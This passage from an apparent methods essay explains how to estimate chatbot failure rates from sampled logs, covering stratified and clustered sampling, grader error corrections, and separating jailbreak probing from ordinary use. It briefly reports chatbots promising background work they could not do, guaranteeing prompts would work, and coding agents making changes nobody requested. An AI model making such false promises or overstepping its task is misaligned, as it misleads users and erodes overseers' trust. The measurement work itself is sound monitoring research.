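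Even so, a single week's rate is a poor summary of a model. Analysts comparing two models should use windows of similar length, at a similar stage after release, and publish the weekly rates alongside the average. The time of year can also affect the rates. GPT-5's window included the start of the school year in many countries, while GPT-5.2's ran from 11 December to 31 January, across the winter holidays. A difference between their failure rates could partly reflect fewer requests for homework help during the holidays.

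The best period to sample for a forecast may differ from the best one for a historical summary. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods for broader coverage and some protection against seasonal swings, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have worked better. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, explains that product changes, new tools, world events and seasons can all alter what people ask. The last few weeks before a release are therefore a sensible starting point for predicting the next few. A summary of a whole year needs samples from throughout that year.

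### Drawing at random

In a *simple random sample*, every unit in the frame has the same chance of selection. One way to draw 4,000 conversations is to give each one in the frame a random number and keep the 4,000 with the smallest numbers. Taking the latest 4,000, or the 4,000 that users complained about, is quicker but gives no basis for estimating the overall rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules, and finds that this share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

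The analyst has to sample the same unit that the rate counts, such as a turn or a conversation, or correct for the difference. Williams and colleagues sampled user turns uniformly, which suits a rate per turn. Anthropic sampled in two ways for *Clio* (2024), its system for summarising how people use Claude. For some results it sampled the model's replies and then removed duplicates from the same conversation, which made longer conversations more likely to be included. For others it sampled conversations directly, so that each counted equally.

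A company's log may hold only a sample of its chatbot's conversations. Chatterji and colleagues drew from a table that held part of ChatGPT's traffic, and that share changed over time. If a log kept one conversation in ten during May and one in 100 during June, a random draw from it would overrepresent May tenfold relative to June. Each June conversation in the sample therefore has to count ten times as much as each May one.

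For a simple random sample of *n* units and a failure rate *p*, the standard error is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. When failures are rare, the standard error as a fraction of the rate is about one over the square root of the number of failures found. A sample with 100 failures therefore has a relative standard error of about 10%, regardless of how many acceptable replies it contains. If the true rate were 0.149%, a simple random sample of 4,000 conversations would contain about six failures, giving a relative standard error of 41%.

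### Sampling more where failures are likely

A *stratified sample* can make better use of the same grading effort. The analyst divides the frame into groups, samples each one separately and weights the results back to the groups' true sizes. Meta stratifies its samples for some kinds of violation. For example, if people viewed violations more often in Groups than in the main feed, the company would sample views in Groups at a higher rate.

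Suppose an automated flag marks 2% of a chatbot's conversations. Failures occur in 5% of the flagged conversations and 0.05% of the rest. An analyst grades 2,000 conversations from each group.

| Group | Share of all conversations | Failure rate | Graded | Expected failures found | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2% | 5% | 2,000 | 100 | 0.100 points |
| Unflagged | 98% | 0.05% | 2,000 | 1 | 0.049 points |
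| All | 100% | 0.149% | 4,000 | 101 | 0.149 points |

Dividing 101 failures by 4,000 conversations gives 2.5%, about 17 times the true rate, because flagged conversations make up half the sample and only 2% of the traffic. Multiplying each group's failure rate by its share of traffic gives the right answer:

(0.02 × 5%) + (0.98 × 0.05%) = 0.149%

The standard error must also account for the weights. The analyst multiplies each group's squared share of traffic by that group's *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, adds the results across groups and takes the square root. Here the standard error is 0.050 percentage points, or about 34% of the true rate. The simple random sample of 4,000 had a relative standard error of 41%, and it would have to be about 6,000 to match the stratified sample's precision.

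That is a small gain from a flag that makes failures 100 times easier to find, because the unflagged group still holds a third of all failures and the analyst expects to find just one of them. Each unflagged failure adds 0.049 percentage points to the estimate, while each flagged one adds 0.001. If the 2,000 unflagged conversations contain no failures, which has a 37% chance, the estimate will be around 0.10%. With two failures, it will be around 0.20%. The unflagged group accounts for 96% of the variance (the square of the standard error), so grading more flagged conversations would barely help.

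An even split is therefore a poor choice. The best split of the 4,000 conversations is about 660 flagged and 3,340 unflagged, which cuts the relative standard error to 28%. A better flag would help more. If the flagged 2% contained 95% of all failures instead of two thirds, even an equal split would give a relative standard error of about 15%.

The formula is misleading when the unflagged sample contains no failures. It then assigns zero uncertainty to the unflagged group, even though that group may contain a third of the failures. The analyst therefore needs an upper bound designed for a count of zero.

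Dobi and colleagues refine this method by giving every item on Pinterest its own chance of selection, rather than sorting items into two groups. An item's chance rises with its number of views and with a risk score from the site's safety models. They then divide each sampled item's contribution to the estimate by its chance of selection, which corrects for the uneven sampling. They use the risk scores only for sampling and weighting, not to judge the items, so a misleading score widens the interval without biasing the estimate. Every item also keeps some chance of selection, however low its score. This matters for chatbot logs too, because weighting can't make up for a type of conversation that could never be sampled.

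Pinterest's dashboards include Kish's *effective sample size* as a warning about uneven weights. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. The measure depends only on the weights, not on how the failures are distributed, so its value of about 2,080 for the 4,000 conversations above doesn't show that stratifying made the sample worse. The team checks it alongside the number of violations found and the width of the interval.

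### Worsening sentiment as a flag

OpenAI has tested worsening user mood as a possible flag on real traffic. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs of this and assess whether the chatbot had caused it. Conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written standard for how its models should behave.

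Many of the examples come from ordinary use. One user ran an Excel macro written by ChatGPT and found that it had deleted entire rows of data. Another waited hours for work that the chatbot had promised to do in the background but could not do. A filter built to catch jailbreaks would probably miss both cases.

A doubling helps find examples to study, which was Sheahan's aim, but it can improve the precision of an estimate only slightly. Sheahan doesn't report what share of conversations the flag marked, or the violation rate in either group, but suppose the share was 10%. Taking half the sample from that 10% would make the standard error about 23% larger than in a simple random sample of the same size, because the other half would have to represent 90% of the traffic. Even the best possible split would shrink the standard error by no more than about 1.5%, whatever share the flag marked.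 Sentiment might be more valuable as one input to a risk score, or for particular failures to which users react strongly.

Oversampling on user sentiment also has limits. Most WildChat conversations end after one reply, so the user gives no sign of what they thought of it. Someone in a delusional spiral may grow happier as the chatbot agrees with them. Frustration can also come from a failed attempt to get past a content filter. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user grew annoyed when prompts failed after ChatGPT had guaranteed they would work. An analyst who oversamples on sentiment still has to grade many conversations in which the user seemed content.

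### Many turns from one user

In a *user-clustered sample*, the analyst selects users first and then takes several turns or conversations from each. This is the natural design for estimating a rate per user-week, and often the only option when volunteers donate their chat histories. Its drawback is that one person's turns tend to resemble each other. If someone relies on a particular jailbreak, the analyst can largely predict their eleventh turn after grading ten, and would learn more from a different user's turn.

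The *design effect* expresses the loss as a multiple of the variance. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a formula for it from the statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the average number of turns per user, and ρ measures how alike the results for one user are, from 0 (no more alike than results for different users) to 1 (identical). With 20 turns from each of 200 users and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, and the 4,000 turns carry as much information as about 830 from separate users. Capping the turns per user reduces this loss. With the same ρ, the six-message cap in one of Chatterji and colleagues' samples would keep the design effect at or below 2.

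In large donated logs, even a slight resemblance between conversations from the same user can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected 138,231 conversations from 300 ChatGPT users, or about 460 each. If ρ were 0.01, these would be as informative as about 25,000 conversations from separate users. The figure would be lower if some donors contributed far more than others, because the formula assumes that each contributed the same number.

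Clustering is a smaller problem when the analyst draws turns directly from a huge log, because few users will appear twice. In an enlarged version of WildChat, *Bowling with ChatGPT* counts 2.6 million users and identifies 300 "power users" who account for 2.6% of the conversations. A random sample of 4,000 conversations would include about 100 from that group. *GYROval*, citing Abadie and colleagues, notes that whether a clustering correction is needed depends on how the sample was drawn, and that similarity within clusters does not by itself make one necessary.

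Williams and colleagues calculated their error bars with the simple formula, which ignores which user each turn came from. Because they drew turns uniformly, the error bars should be about right for the rate within the sampled window. They are too narrow for predicting the following month's rate, because by then some heavy users will have left and others will have found new jailbreaks.

For a clustered sample, the analyst can calculate the standard error from the data without knowing ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the method for test questions that come in groups, and it works the same way with users in place of groups. For each user, the analyst subtracts the expected number of failures (that user's turns × the overall failure rate) from the actual number and squares the difference. The standard error is then:

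√(sum of the squared differences) / total number of turns

Suppose the 4,000 turns from 200 users contain 40 failures, a rate of 1%. If 40 users had one failure each, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 1.3%. If four users had ten failures each, the standard error is 0.49 points and the interval runs from nearly zero to 2%. The simple formula gives 0.16 points in both cases because it doesn't account for which user each failure came from.

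Differences of this size occur in practice. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the simple one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) can calculate clustered standard errors.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters, below which the standard errors tend to be too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against normal-approximation intervals in small samples, including clustered ones, and favours a Bayesian model that represents the clusters explicitly. When failures are rare, even 200 users may be too few if only four of them had a failure.

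The analyst can also bootstrap by user, drawing 200 users from the original 200 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeping all of each user's turns and their weights. The analyst recalculates the failure rate for several thousand such draws and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple tests but allows it for complicated sampling schemes, and a weighted, clustered sample is one of these. In the example with four affected users, about 2% of the draws would include none of them and give a failure rate of zero. To narrow that interval, the analyst would need to recruit more users, because further turns from the same 200 would mostly repeat what each user's first 20 had shown.

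## Judging the sampled conversations

After the analyst draws a sample, a *grader* decides which replies are failures. The grader may be a person, a language model with written instructions, or a smaller program trained to recognise one kind of content. A larger sample reduces sampling error but does not make the grader more accurate, and when failures are rare, the grader's mistakes can easily outnumber them.

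### From a standard to a grading rule

A standard such as "the chatbot should be honest about its work" is too vague to grade by. A grading rule narrows it to something a reader can check in the log, such as "The reply claims that the model ran a search, test or calculation, and the log shows no such action." The rule also has to specify how much graders see (one reply, the whole conversation, or the tool calls and reasoning text as well) and let them answer "cannot tell" when the log doesn't settle the question, because otherwise they will guess.

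Rules that involve counting are easier to apply consistently. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied Meta's coding agents, which are models that use tools to work through programming tasks in many steps. One sign of the failure it calls an "infinite loop" is that an agent makes the same or similar tool calls three or more times in a row. Three may be too few, since programmers often rerun a test, but graders who disagree about the threshold can still apply the rule in much the same way.

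At least two people should then label the same few hundred conversations without seeing each other's answers. The share of cases on which they agree is a misleading measure when failures are rare. Two graders who each flag 1% of replies at random will agree on 98% of them, because both pass nearly everything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

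Kappa measures agreement between graders, with random graders scoring about 0 and perfect agreement scoring 1. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, two models read WildChat transcripts and judged whether each conversation contained a failure that the user had visibly reacted to. They agreed 95% of the time, but kappa was only 0.54.

A low kappa often means the rule is unclear. The labellers discuss their disagreements, rewrite the rule and try it on a fresh batch. The analyst then adjusts the grader's instructions using one set of labelled cases and tests them on a separate set. The test measures the grader's *sensitivity*, the share of true failures it catches, and its *specificity*, the share of acceptable replies it passes.

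Before counting starts, the analyst freezes the grading rule, the instructions and the version of any model used for grading. If the rule turns out to be wrong, the analyst has to correct it and regrade the whole sample. An earlier version of *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* found that users did not achieve their goal in 18% of 168,563 conversations. The revised version uses a broader definition of failure that includes inadequate answers, and finds failures in 63% of 100,000. Both samples come from WildChat and exclude adversarial conversations, so most of the difference probably comes from the grading.

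### People, models and classifiers

Human judgments are the usual standard for evaluating other graders, but people are slow. Reading 100,000 conversations at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours. *Clio* puts the cost of processing that many with Anthropic's system at $48.81 in 2024. That covered summarizing and grouping the conversations, not judging whether the chatbot had failed, but even a more expensive grading model would still cost far less than human readers.

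Human graders also get tired, disagree with each other and may find the material distressing. They often lack the expertise to judge a reply, since one conversation may involve debugging complex code and the next may switch between languages. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* found that its model grader caught problems the researchers tended to overlook. A human grader may accept a confident wrong answer for the same reason the user did.

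Model graders can quote the passage behind each verdict, which makes the verdict easier to check. But a model that misreads sarcasm or fiction is likely to do so throughout the sample. A grader may also miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions for customers, found that a model grader in production use had a sensitivity of about 20%. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, but without human labels that result can't be used to estimate the true failure rate.

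Small classifiers cost even less to run, so a company can use them on all its traffic, and they usually give the same answer to the same text. But superficial features can mislead them. When Anthropic used Clio to look for errors in its safety classifiers, it found that they had flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures and requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs contain so much personal information. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. *Clio* treated a model's "concern scores" as the correct answers in this comparison, so some of the apparent errors may be the model's.

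### Why small errors matter when failures are rare

Suppose a chatbot fails in 0.1% of its replies, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. In a sample of 100,000 replies, the expected results are roughly:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable replies | 500 | 99,400 | 99,900 |
| All replies | 590 | 99,410 | 100,000 |

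The grader flags 0.59% of replies, almost six times the true failure rate, and only 15% of the flagged replies are real failures. Its false positives and missed failures don't cancel out, because there are 999 acceptable replies for every failure.

The same grader works well on adversarial conversations. If 20% of replies to adversarial users are failures, it flags 18.4% of all replies to those users, and 98% of the flagged replies are failures. A company could therefore validate a grader on its stress tests and still get a badly wrong failure rate for ordinary use. The true failure rate here is 200 times as high in adversarial use as in ordinary use, but the uncorrected flagged rate is only 31 times as high.

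Companies publish violation rates well below 0.1%. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests violating its election policies appeared in about 0.002% of conversations. At that rate, even a grader with 99.99% specificity would produce about five false flags for every real violation.

### Correcting the flagged rate

The flagged rate combines failures that the grader caught with acceptable replies that it flagged by mistake:

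flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which its authors published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0059 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1), or 0.1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for model graders. It estimates sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set*, a separate collection of cases with human labels.

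The correction depends heavily on the specificity. If the grader flags 0.59% of replies, the corrected rate changes as follows:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.5% | 0.10% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 0.11% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 0.21% |
| 90% | 99.4% | −0.01% |

A ten-point error in sensitivity barely changes the estimated rate, but an error of a tenth of a point in specificity doubles it or makes it negative. A negative rate, which is impossible, means that the assumed number of false flags exceeds the number of flags.

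Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of labelling. With 1,000 acceptable replies in the calibration set, the grader would flag about five, and the standard error of the specificity would be 0.22 percentage points. That uncertainty alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of 0.25 points, two and a half times the rate. Reducing the corrected rate's standard error to 0.02 points would take about 155,000 acceptable replies. People who labelled that many randomly chosen replies would find about 155 failures and could estimate the rate more precisely without the grader.

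*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the result also becomes unstable when the formula's denominator is small. If sensitivity and specificity sum to 100%, the grader flags failures and acceptable replies equally often, so its flags provide no information about the true rate.

A confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives such an interval and a method for dividing the labelling effort between estimating the two. In the example, nearly all the effort should go into labelling acceptable replies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a bootstrap instead. Its grader, GPT-5.4, classified pairs of comments by different reviewers of the same scientific paper as similar or dissimilar. It was correct on 61 of the 70 pairs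 labelled similar and 91 of the 94 labelled dissimilar. Each of the 10,000 bootstrap rounds resamples the 82 papers, randomly draws a new sensitivity and specificity based on the 70 and 94 labelled pairs, and applies the Rogan-Gladen correction with the new figures.

An analyst of chatbot logs could add the same random draw when bootstrapping by user. But a calibration set of that size would not be useful for studying rare failures, since three mistakes in 94 is a false-flag rate of about 3% on acceptable replies.

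The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate throughout the data. A grader that is nearly perfect on recipes may often wrongly flag horror stories, so a calibration set with too few stories will overstate its specificity for the sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing a calibration set for a new chatbot involves a similar assumption. If the new chatbot's failures are subtler and the grader misses more of them, the corrected rate will fall even if the chatbot fails just as often.

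### Combining human labels with a model's flags

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random subset of replies, and the analyst uses the grader's flags to adjust for the luck of the draw. In a refined version called PPI++, the estimate is:

estimated rate = failure rate in labelled subset + λ × (flagged rate in full sample − flagged rate in labelled subset)

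Suppose people label 2,000 random replies and find three failures, a rate of 0.15%. The grader flags 0.75% of those replies but only 0.59% of the full sample, so the labelled replies probably include a slightly higher share of failures than the full sample. To correct for this, the analyst subtracts λ times the difference between the two flag rates, choosing the weight λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. With the error rates above, the best λ is about 0.15, which gives an estimate of 0.13%.

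The original method in effect sets λ to 1. Here that would give an estimate of −0.01%, with a standard error more than twice that of the human labels alone. The best λ reduces the standard error of the human labels by only about 7%, because most of the grader's flags are false. Prediction-powered inference helps far more when the grader's verdicts closely match people's.

When failures are this rare, the same 2,000 human labels are more useful in a sample stratified by whether the grader flagged the reply. People read all 590 flagged replies in the 100,000 and a random 1,410 of the rest. This cuts the standard error from about 0.07 percentage points to 0.03, and false flags no longer matter because people reject them. The ten failures that the grader missed are still a problem, because there is an 87% chance that the 1,410 unflagged replies include none of them.

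### Why complaints are a poor measure

Counting complaints would take much less work than grading. A company can count thumbs-down clicks, angry replies or reports from a flagging button, like the one in Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot. But users may complain about a refusal that the written standard requires, and they can't complain about an error they haven't noticed.

*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* estimates how many failures users leave unmentioned. In 79% of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no sign of a problem. The user reacted to the failure in 12%, and reacted to some problems but missed others in 9%. Most of these conversations had only one turn, so many users had no chance to react. Among longer conversations, the share with no reaction was 50%.

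A model tagged each conversation with about 60 signals, such as a factual error or a correction by the user, and used those tags to decide whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted. When two models made that decision from the same signals, their kappa was 0.84. It fell to 0.62 when they worked from the transcripts alone. The lower figure is the better guide to how well two independent graders would agree, because shared signals already determine much of the decision. Agreement was also lower on some signals of hidden failures than on what users did, with a kappa of 0.49 for factual errors and 0.70 for corrections by the user.

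These figures measure agreement between models, which may share blind spots. For the earlier version, the two researchers each read 100 transcripts alongside the model's analysis. That is a weaker test than labelling the transcripts without seeing the model's answers, because a plausible explanation can persuade a reader that there was a failure.

False flags would also inflate the 79%, because users rarely react to a failure that didn't happen. If a quarter of the flagged conversations contained no real failure, and all of these were in the "no reaction" group, the true share would be 72%. Most failures would still go unmentioned, at least in WildChat's mix of short conversations.

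Complaints are also a biased measure of where failures occur. The earlier version found that visible failures were unusually common in software development, where users can run the code and see that it doesn't work. Someone who asks for a summary of an unfamiliar subject has no similar way to check it. A company that ranked topics by complaints might therefore focus on coding and miss errors in other subjects.

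Complaints are more useful for discovering kinds of failure, which is how Nanda and colleagues used them. They read hundreds of agent sessions that Meta's engineers had marked with "Dislike" and sorted the problems into categories. They then built model classifiers for these categories and ran them on about 42,900 randomly sampled sessions from five weeks of use. The classifiers found at least one problem in 29.2% of them:

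| Problem | Share of sessions flagged |
|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 15.95% |
| Repeatedly failed to use a tool correctly | 14.02% |
| Made changes nobody had requested | 6.62% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.21% |

The shares add up to more than 29.2% because a session could have several problems. These figures come from a random sample, so they are far better evidence of frequency than the dislikes, but they are not corrected for classifier errors. Nanda and colleagues required at least 80% of a classifier's flags to be right, but they don't report sensitivity. If exactly 80% of the flagged sessions had a real problem, the classifiers would have correctly flagged 23% of all sessions. If they also missed three in ten of the sessions with real problems, the true rate would be 33%. The categories came from sessions that engineers disliked, so a type of failure that engineers never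 notice would be missing from both the list and the total.

The study also found that Opus 4.5 had fewer instruction-following failures than Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% against 18.7%) but got stuck in loops more often (3.6% against 2.2%). These differences are too large to be sampling noise, but they are reliable only if the classifiers make mistakes at similar rates on both models.

### What Clio's privacy protection costs

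Companies have good reason not to let analysts read users' conversations. Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, uses Claude models to read them instead. One model extracts attributes of each conversation, such as its topic or task, and leaves out private details. The system groups conversations with similar attributes, and another model gives each group a title and a short summary. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any group whose summary still contains private information. Analysts see only the summaries and statistics.

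To validate the system, Anthropic staff read 200 conversations and compared them with Claude's summaries. Summaries were accurate for 93% of the 100 random conversations and 98% of the 100 that safety tools had flagged. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests, though they usually kept the more harmful ones. Counts based on summaries could therefore miss a subtle failure in a long conversation, such as an invented citation in an otherwise helpful answer.

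The team also had Claude rate how concerning each of the 200 conversations was, on a scale from 1 to 5, and found a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings. Claude therefore put the conversations in a similar order to the human raters, but the correlation doesn't measure its sensitivity or specificity, because a grader that rated everything one point too high could still have a perfect rank correlation.

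In another test, Claude wrote 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right one. Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about harmful topics. *Clio* attributes part of the drop to the lower quality of these conversations, since Claude was evasive about such topics. These results support Clio's estimates of how common broad topics are, but an error rate of 6% is far too high for counting failures that occur in one conversation in 1,000.

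The privacy protections also make Clio's output harder to check. An analyst who doubts that a group of conversations contains failures can't open a few and read them. The minimum group size removes rare failures, and *Clio* warns that the system cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts, so it can verify results that readers of its published figures can't.

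Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Three outside research groups designed their own studies, Anthropic ran the data collection, and the groups analysed the aggregate results. This lets outsiders choose the questions, but they can't label a random sample of the underlying conversations from aggregate results alone, and they would need those labels to estimate the grader's specificity. Wider access also makes privacy protections more important. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered private details from artificial medical chats in a local copy of the system, and they dispute that the current protections are sufficient.

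A company could make such results easier to check by publishing its grading instructions and the grader's error counts on hand-labelled conversations. It could also run the same grader on public logs, where anyone can compare the verdicts with the transcripts. *Clio* does something similar with examples from WildChat, showing the original message, Claude's summary and the assigned group. The grader's errors on WildChat's mix of conversations may still differ from its errors on Claude's conversations.

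## Separating deliberate probing from ordinary use

After graders find the failures, the analyst must work out which ones users provoked. The overall failure rate is the average of the adversarial and ordinary failure rates, weighted by how much of the data each kind of conversation makes up. The weights must use the same unit as the failure rates. If graders judged single replies, the adversarial weight is the percentage of replies that come from adversarial conversations. This is higher than the percentage of conversations that are adversarial if those conversations run longer than ordinary ones.

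### The two rates in BlenderBot 3

Meta published enough information to calculate this average for BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that adults in the United States could use on a public website from August 2022. Its failure rates don't indicate how often current chatbots fail, but the arithmetic still applies. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the chatbot's first 15 weeks. They labelled a conversation adversarial if the chatbot's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. Three crowdworkers then judged each message in a sample, and the majority decided its rating.

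| Kind of conversation | Share of conversations | Share of bot messages | Bot messages rated inappropriate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74% | 71% | 0.59% | 0.42 points |
| Adversarial | 26% | 29% | 2.4% | 0.69 points |
| All | 100% | 100% | 1.1% | 1.11 points |

About 62% of the inappropriate messages therefore came from adversarial conversations. If those conversations had accounted for 5% of the bot's messages instead of 29%, the overall rate would have been 0.68%, almost two fifths lower, with no change in the model.

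A shift of this kind is quite plausible. Before the launch, Meta tested the chatbot on a small group of people who came through advertisements, and Xu and colleagues report far fewer adversarial conversations among them. After the launch brought press and social media coverage, many users wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Meta and its chief executive. The website's design probably mattered too. In a separate study of the interface, the team found that giving the chatbot a friendly cartoon face encouraged friendlier conversations.

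The two failure rates are less precise than they look. Crowdworkers rated roughly 6,200 bot messages for this comparison. If these were split between the two groups in the same proportion as all bot messages, the raters found only about 26 inappropriate messages in standard conversations and 43 in adversarial ones. The 95% intervals would then be about 0.4% to 0.8% for the standard rate and 1.7% to 3.1% for the adversarial rate. The difference between the groups is too large to be chance, but the 62% figure could easily be off by several percentage points.

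Users could also flag messages themselves, and they marked 0.10% of the bot's messages as inappropriate, about a tenth of the raters' figure. Users flagged nearly the same share of messages in standard conversations (0.099%) as in adversarial ones (0.104%), whereas the raters found a fourfold difference, presumably because people who try to provoke a rude reply don't complain when they get one. Of the messages that users marked inappropriate, the raters judged 46% to be good.

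### How much depends on the 5% rule

Xu and colleagues call their split "relatively arbitrary", and it has some odd effects. One flagged message makes a conversation adversarial if it has fewer than 20 messages, counting both sides, but a conversation of average length, about 23 messages, needs two. The team repeated the analysis with a 2% threshold, where one flag is enough in any conversation of fewer than 50 messages, and a 1% threshold, where one is enough in any of fewer than 100.

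| Flagged messages needed | Adversarial share of conversations | Adversarial share of bot messages | Inappropriate in standard | Inappropriate in adversarial | Inappropriate messages from adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5% | 26% | 29% | 0.59% | 2.4% | 62% |
| More than 2% | 42% | 53% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 88% |
| More than 1% | 47% | 63% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 91% |

Lowering the threshold from 5% to 2% halves the failure rate in standard conversations, although the chatbot and the messages are the same. Meta could have reported either figure as the rate for well-behaved users.

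At the 1% threshold, adversarial conversations average 31 messages and standard ones 16. Some of this gap must come from the labelling rule, because a long conversation has more chances to receive the one flag needed to label it adversarial. A low threshold is therefore especially likely to mislabel long, sincere conversations.

The overall rate shouldn't depend on the threshold, since relabelling a conversation only moves its messages from one row to the other. But the shares and rates in the table imply overall rates of 1.11%, 1.14% and 1.25%. Rounding explains part of the difference. The rest is probably because the raters' sample contained a smaller share of messages from long conversations than the log did.

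The label may also be partly circular, because the paper doesn't specify whether flags on the bot's messages count towards the 5%. If they do, a 20-message conversation with two flagged replies would be labelled adversarial even if the user had written politely. Failures would then be common in the adversarial group partly because they were used to define it.

BlenderBot 3's design limits this circularity. When the classifier judged a draft reply unsafe, the system replaced it with a stock reply before the user saw it. The inappropriate replies that raters found were therefore ones the classifier had missed, and they couldn't have triggered the label. Blocked drafts could have triggered it if the team counted them, and a chatbot that has just drafted two unsafe replies is more likely than usual to produce a third that the classifier misses. Counting only the user's messages would avoid most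 of the circularity, but not all of it, because some people swear at a chatbot after it disappoints them.

The classifier was also weak on this traffic. Its F1 score for unsafe messages, which combines the share it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, was 51 out of 100. An updated version trained on annotated messages from the same deployment scored 98. With the original labels, about a third of the inappropriate user messages fell in standard conversations. Even a perfect classifier of unsafe messages would have grouped people who tested the chatbot with people who were merely abusive or crude, as Xu and colleagues intended. For separating provoked failures from the rest, only the people who tested the chatbot count as adversarial.

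### Detecting probing from single messages

In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how much toxic language and deliberate probing overlap. They took 10,166 opening messages sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, in March and April 2023. Software set aside the messages that were very unlikely to be toxic, and four researchers labelled the rest for toxicity and for jailbreaking, which they defined as deliberately trying to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content. They classed 7.10% of all 10,166 messages as toxic and 1.75% as jailbreaking, so only about a quarter of the toxic messages were jailbreaking attempts.

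Standard moderation tools missed most of those attempts. OpenAI's tool flagged 10.5% of the jailbreaks, and Perspective, a tool built for online comments, flagged 1.2%. HateBERT, a model trained to detect abusive language, flagged 60.5%, but only 6.3% of its toxicity flags were correct. Tools also give different results for ordinary toxicity. In *WildChat*, OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05% of user messages and another classifier, Detoxify, flagged 8.12%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. The team checked cases that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic.

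Undetected probing inflates the measured failure rate for ordinary use. In the earlier invented example, 200 of 1,000 adversarial conversations and 99 of 99,000 ordinary ones contain a failure. An analyst whose tool detects 10.5% of the adversarial conversations would count the other 895 as ordinary, including 179 that contain a failure. The measured failure rate for ordinary use would then be 0.28%, almost three times the true rate of 0.1%.

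A classifier trained on the right kind of data does much better. Lin and colleagues trained one on half of their own messages, and it flagged 83.5% of the jailbreaks in the other half. With that detection rate, the estimated ordinary rate in the example would be 0.13%, still a third too high. But this classifier flags toxicity in general, so its flags can't separate the jailbreaks from the larger number of messages that were just toxic.

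Classifiers built to detect attacks have the opposite weakness. If they rely on wording, they could flag innocent messages that share an attacker's vocabulary. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) lists some realistic examples. One user tells the chatbot to disregard most of the earlier prompts and then asks whether they can claim back a taxi fare. Another pastes in a list of files that a programming tool should ignore and asks whether to add one more. A third gives the chatbot a persona familiar from jailbreaks and asks it to add up some figures.

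### Using the rest of a user's messages

A user's other messages can help when one message is ambiguous. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, developed this idea for a related problem. They wanted chatbots to learn from users' feedback even though some users, whom they call trolls, give false feedback on purpose. One of their methods gives each message a combined trust score:

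trust = α × (score of this message) + (1 − α) × (average score of the user's other messages)

The weight α sets how much the message counts against the user's record. Other methods drop a user entirely if too many of their labels disagree with a model's predictions.

To compare the methods, the team assigned sentences to invented users, about ten each. Half the users were honest, and the other half gave the wrong label, safe or unsafe, to 80% of their sentences. A classifier trained on all the data had an error rate of 31%. Removing suspicious sentences one at a time reduced this to 19%, and removing suspicious users as well reduced it to 12%. Perfect removal would have reduced it to 8%.

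No method helped against trolls who submitted only subtly unsafe sentences and marked them all safe. When all the users were honest, most methods discarded some good data, which raised the error rate from 4% to 5% or 6%.

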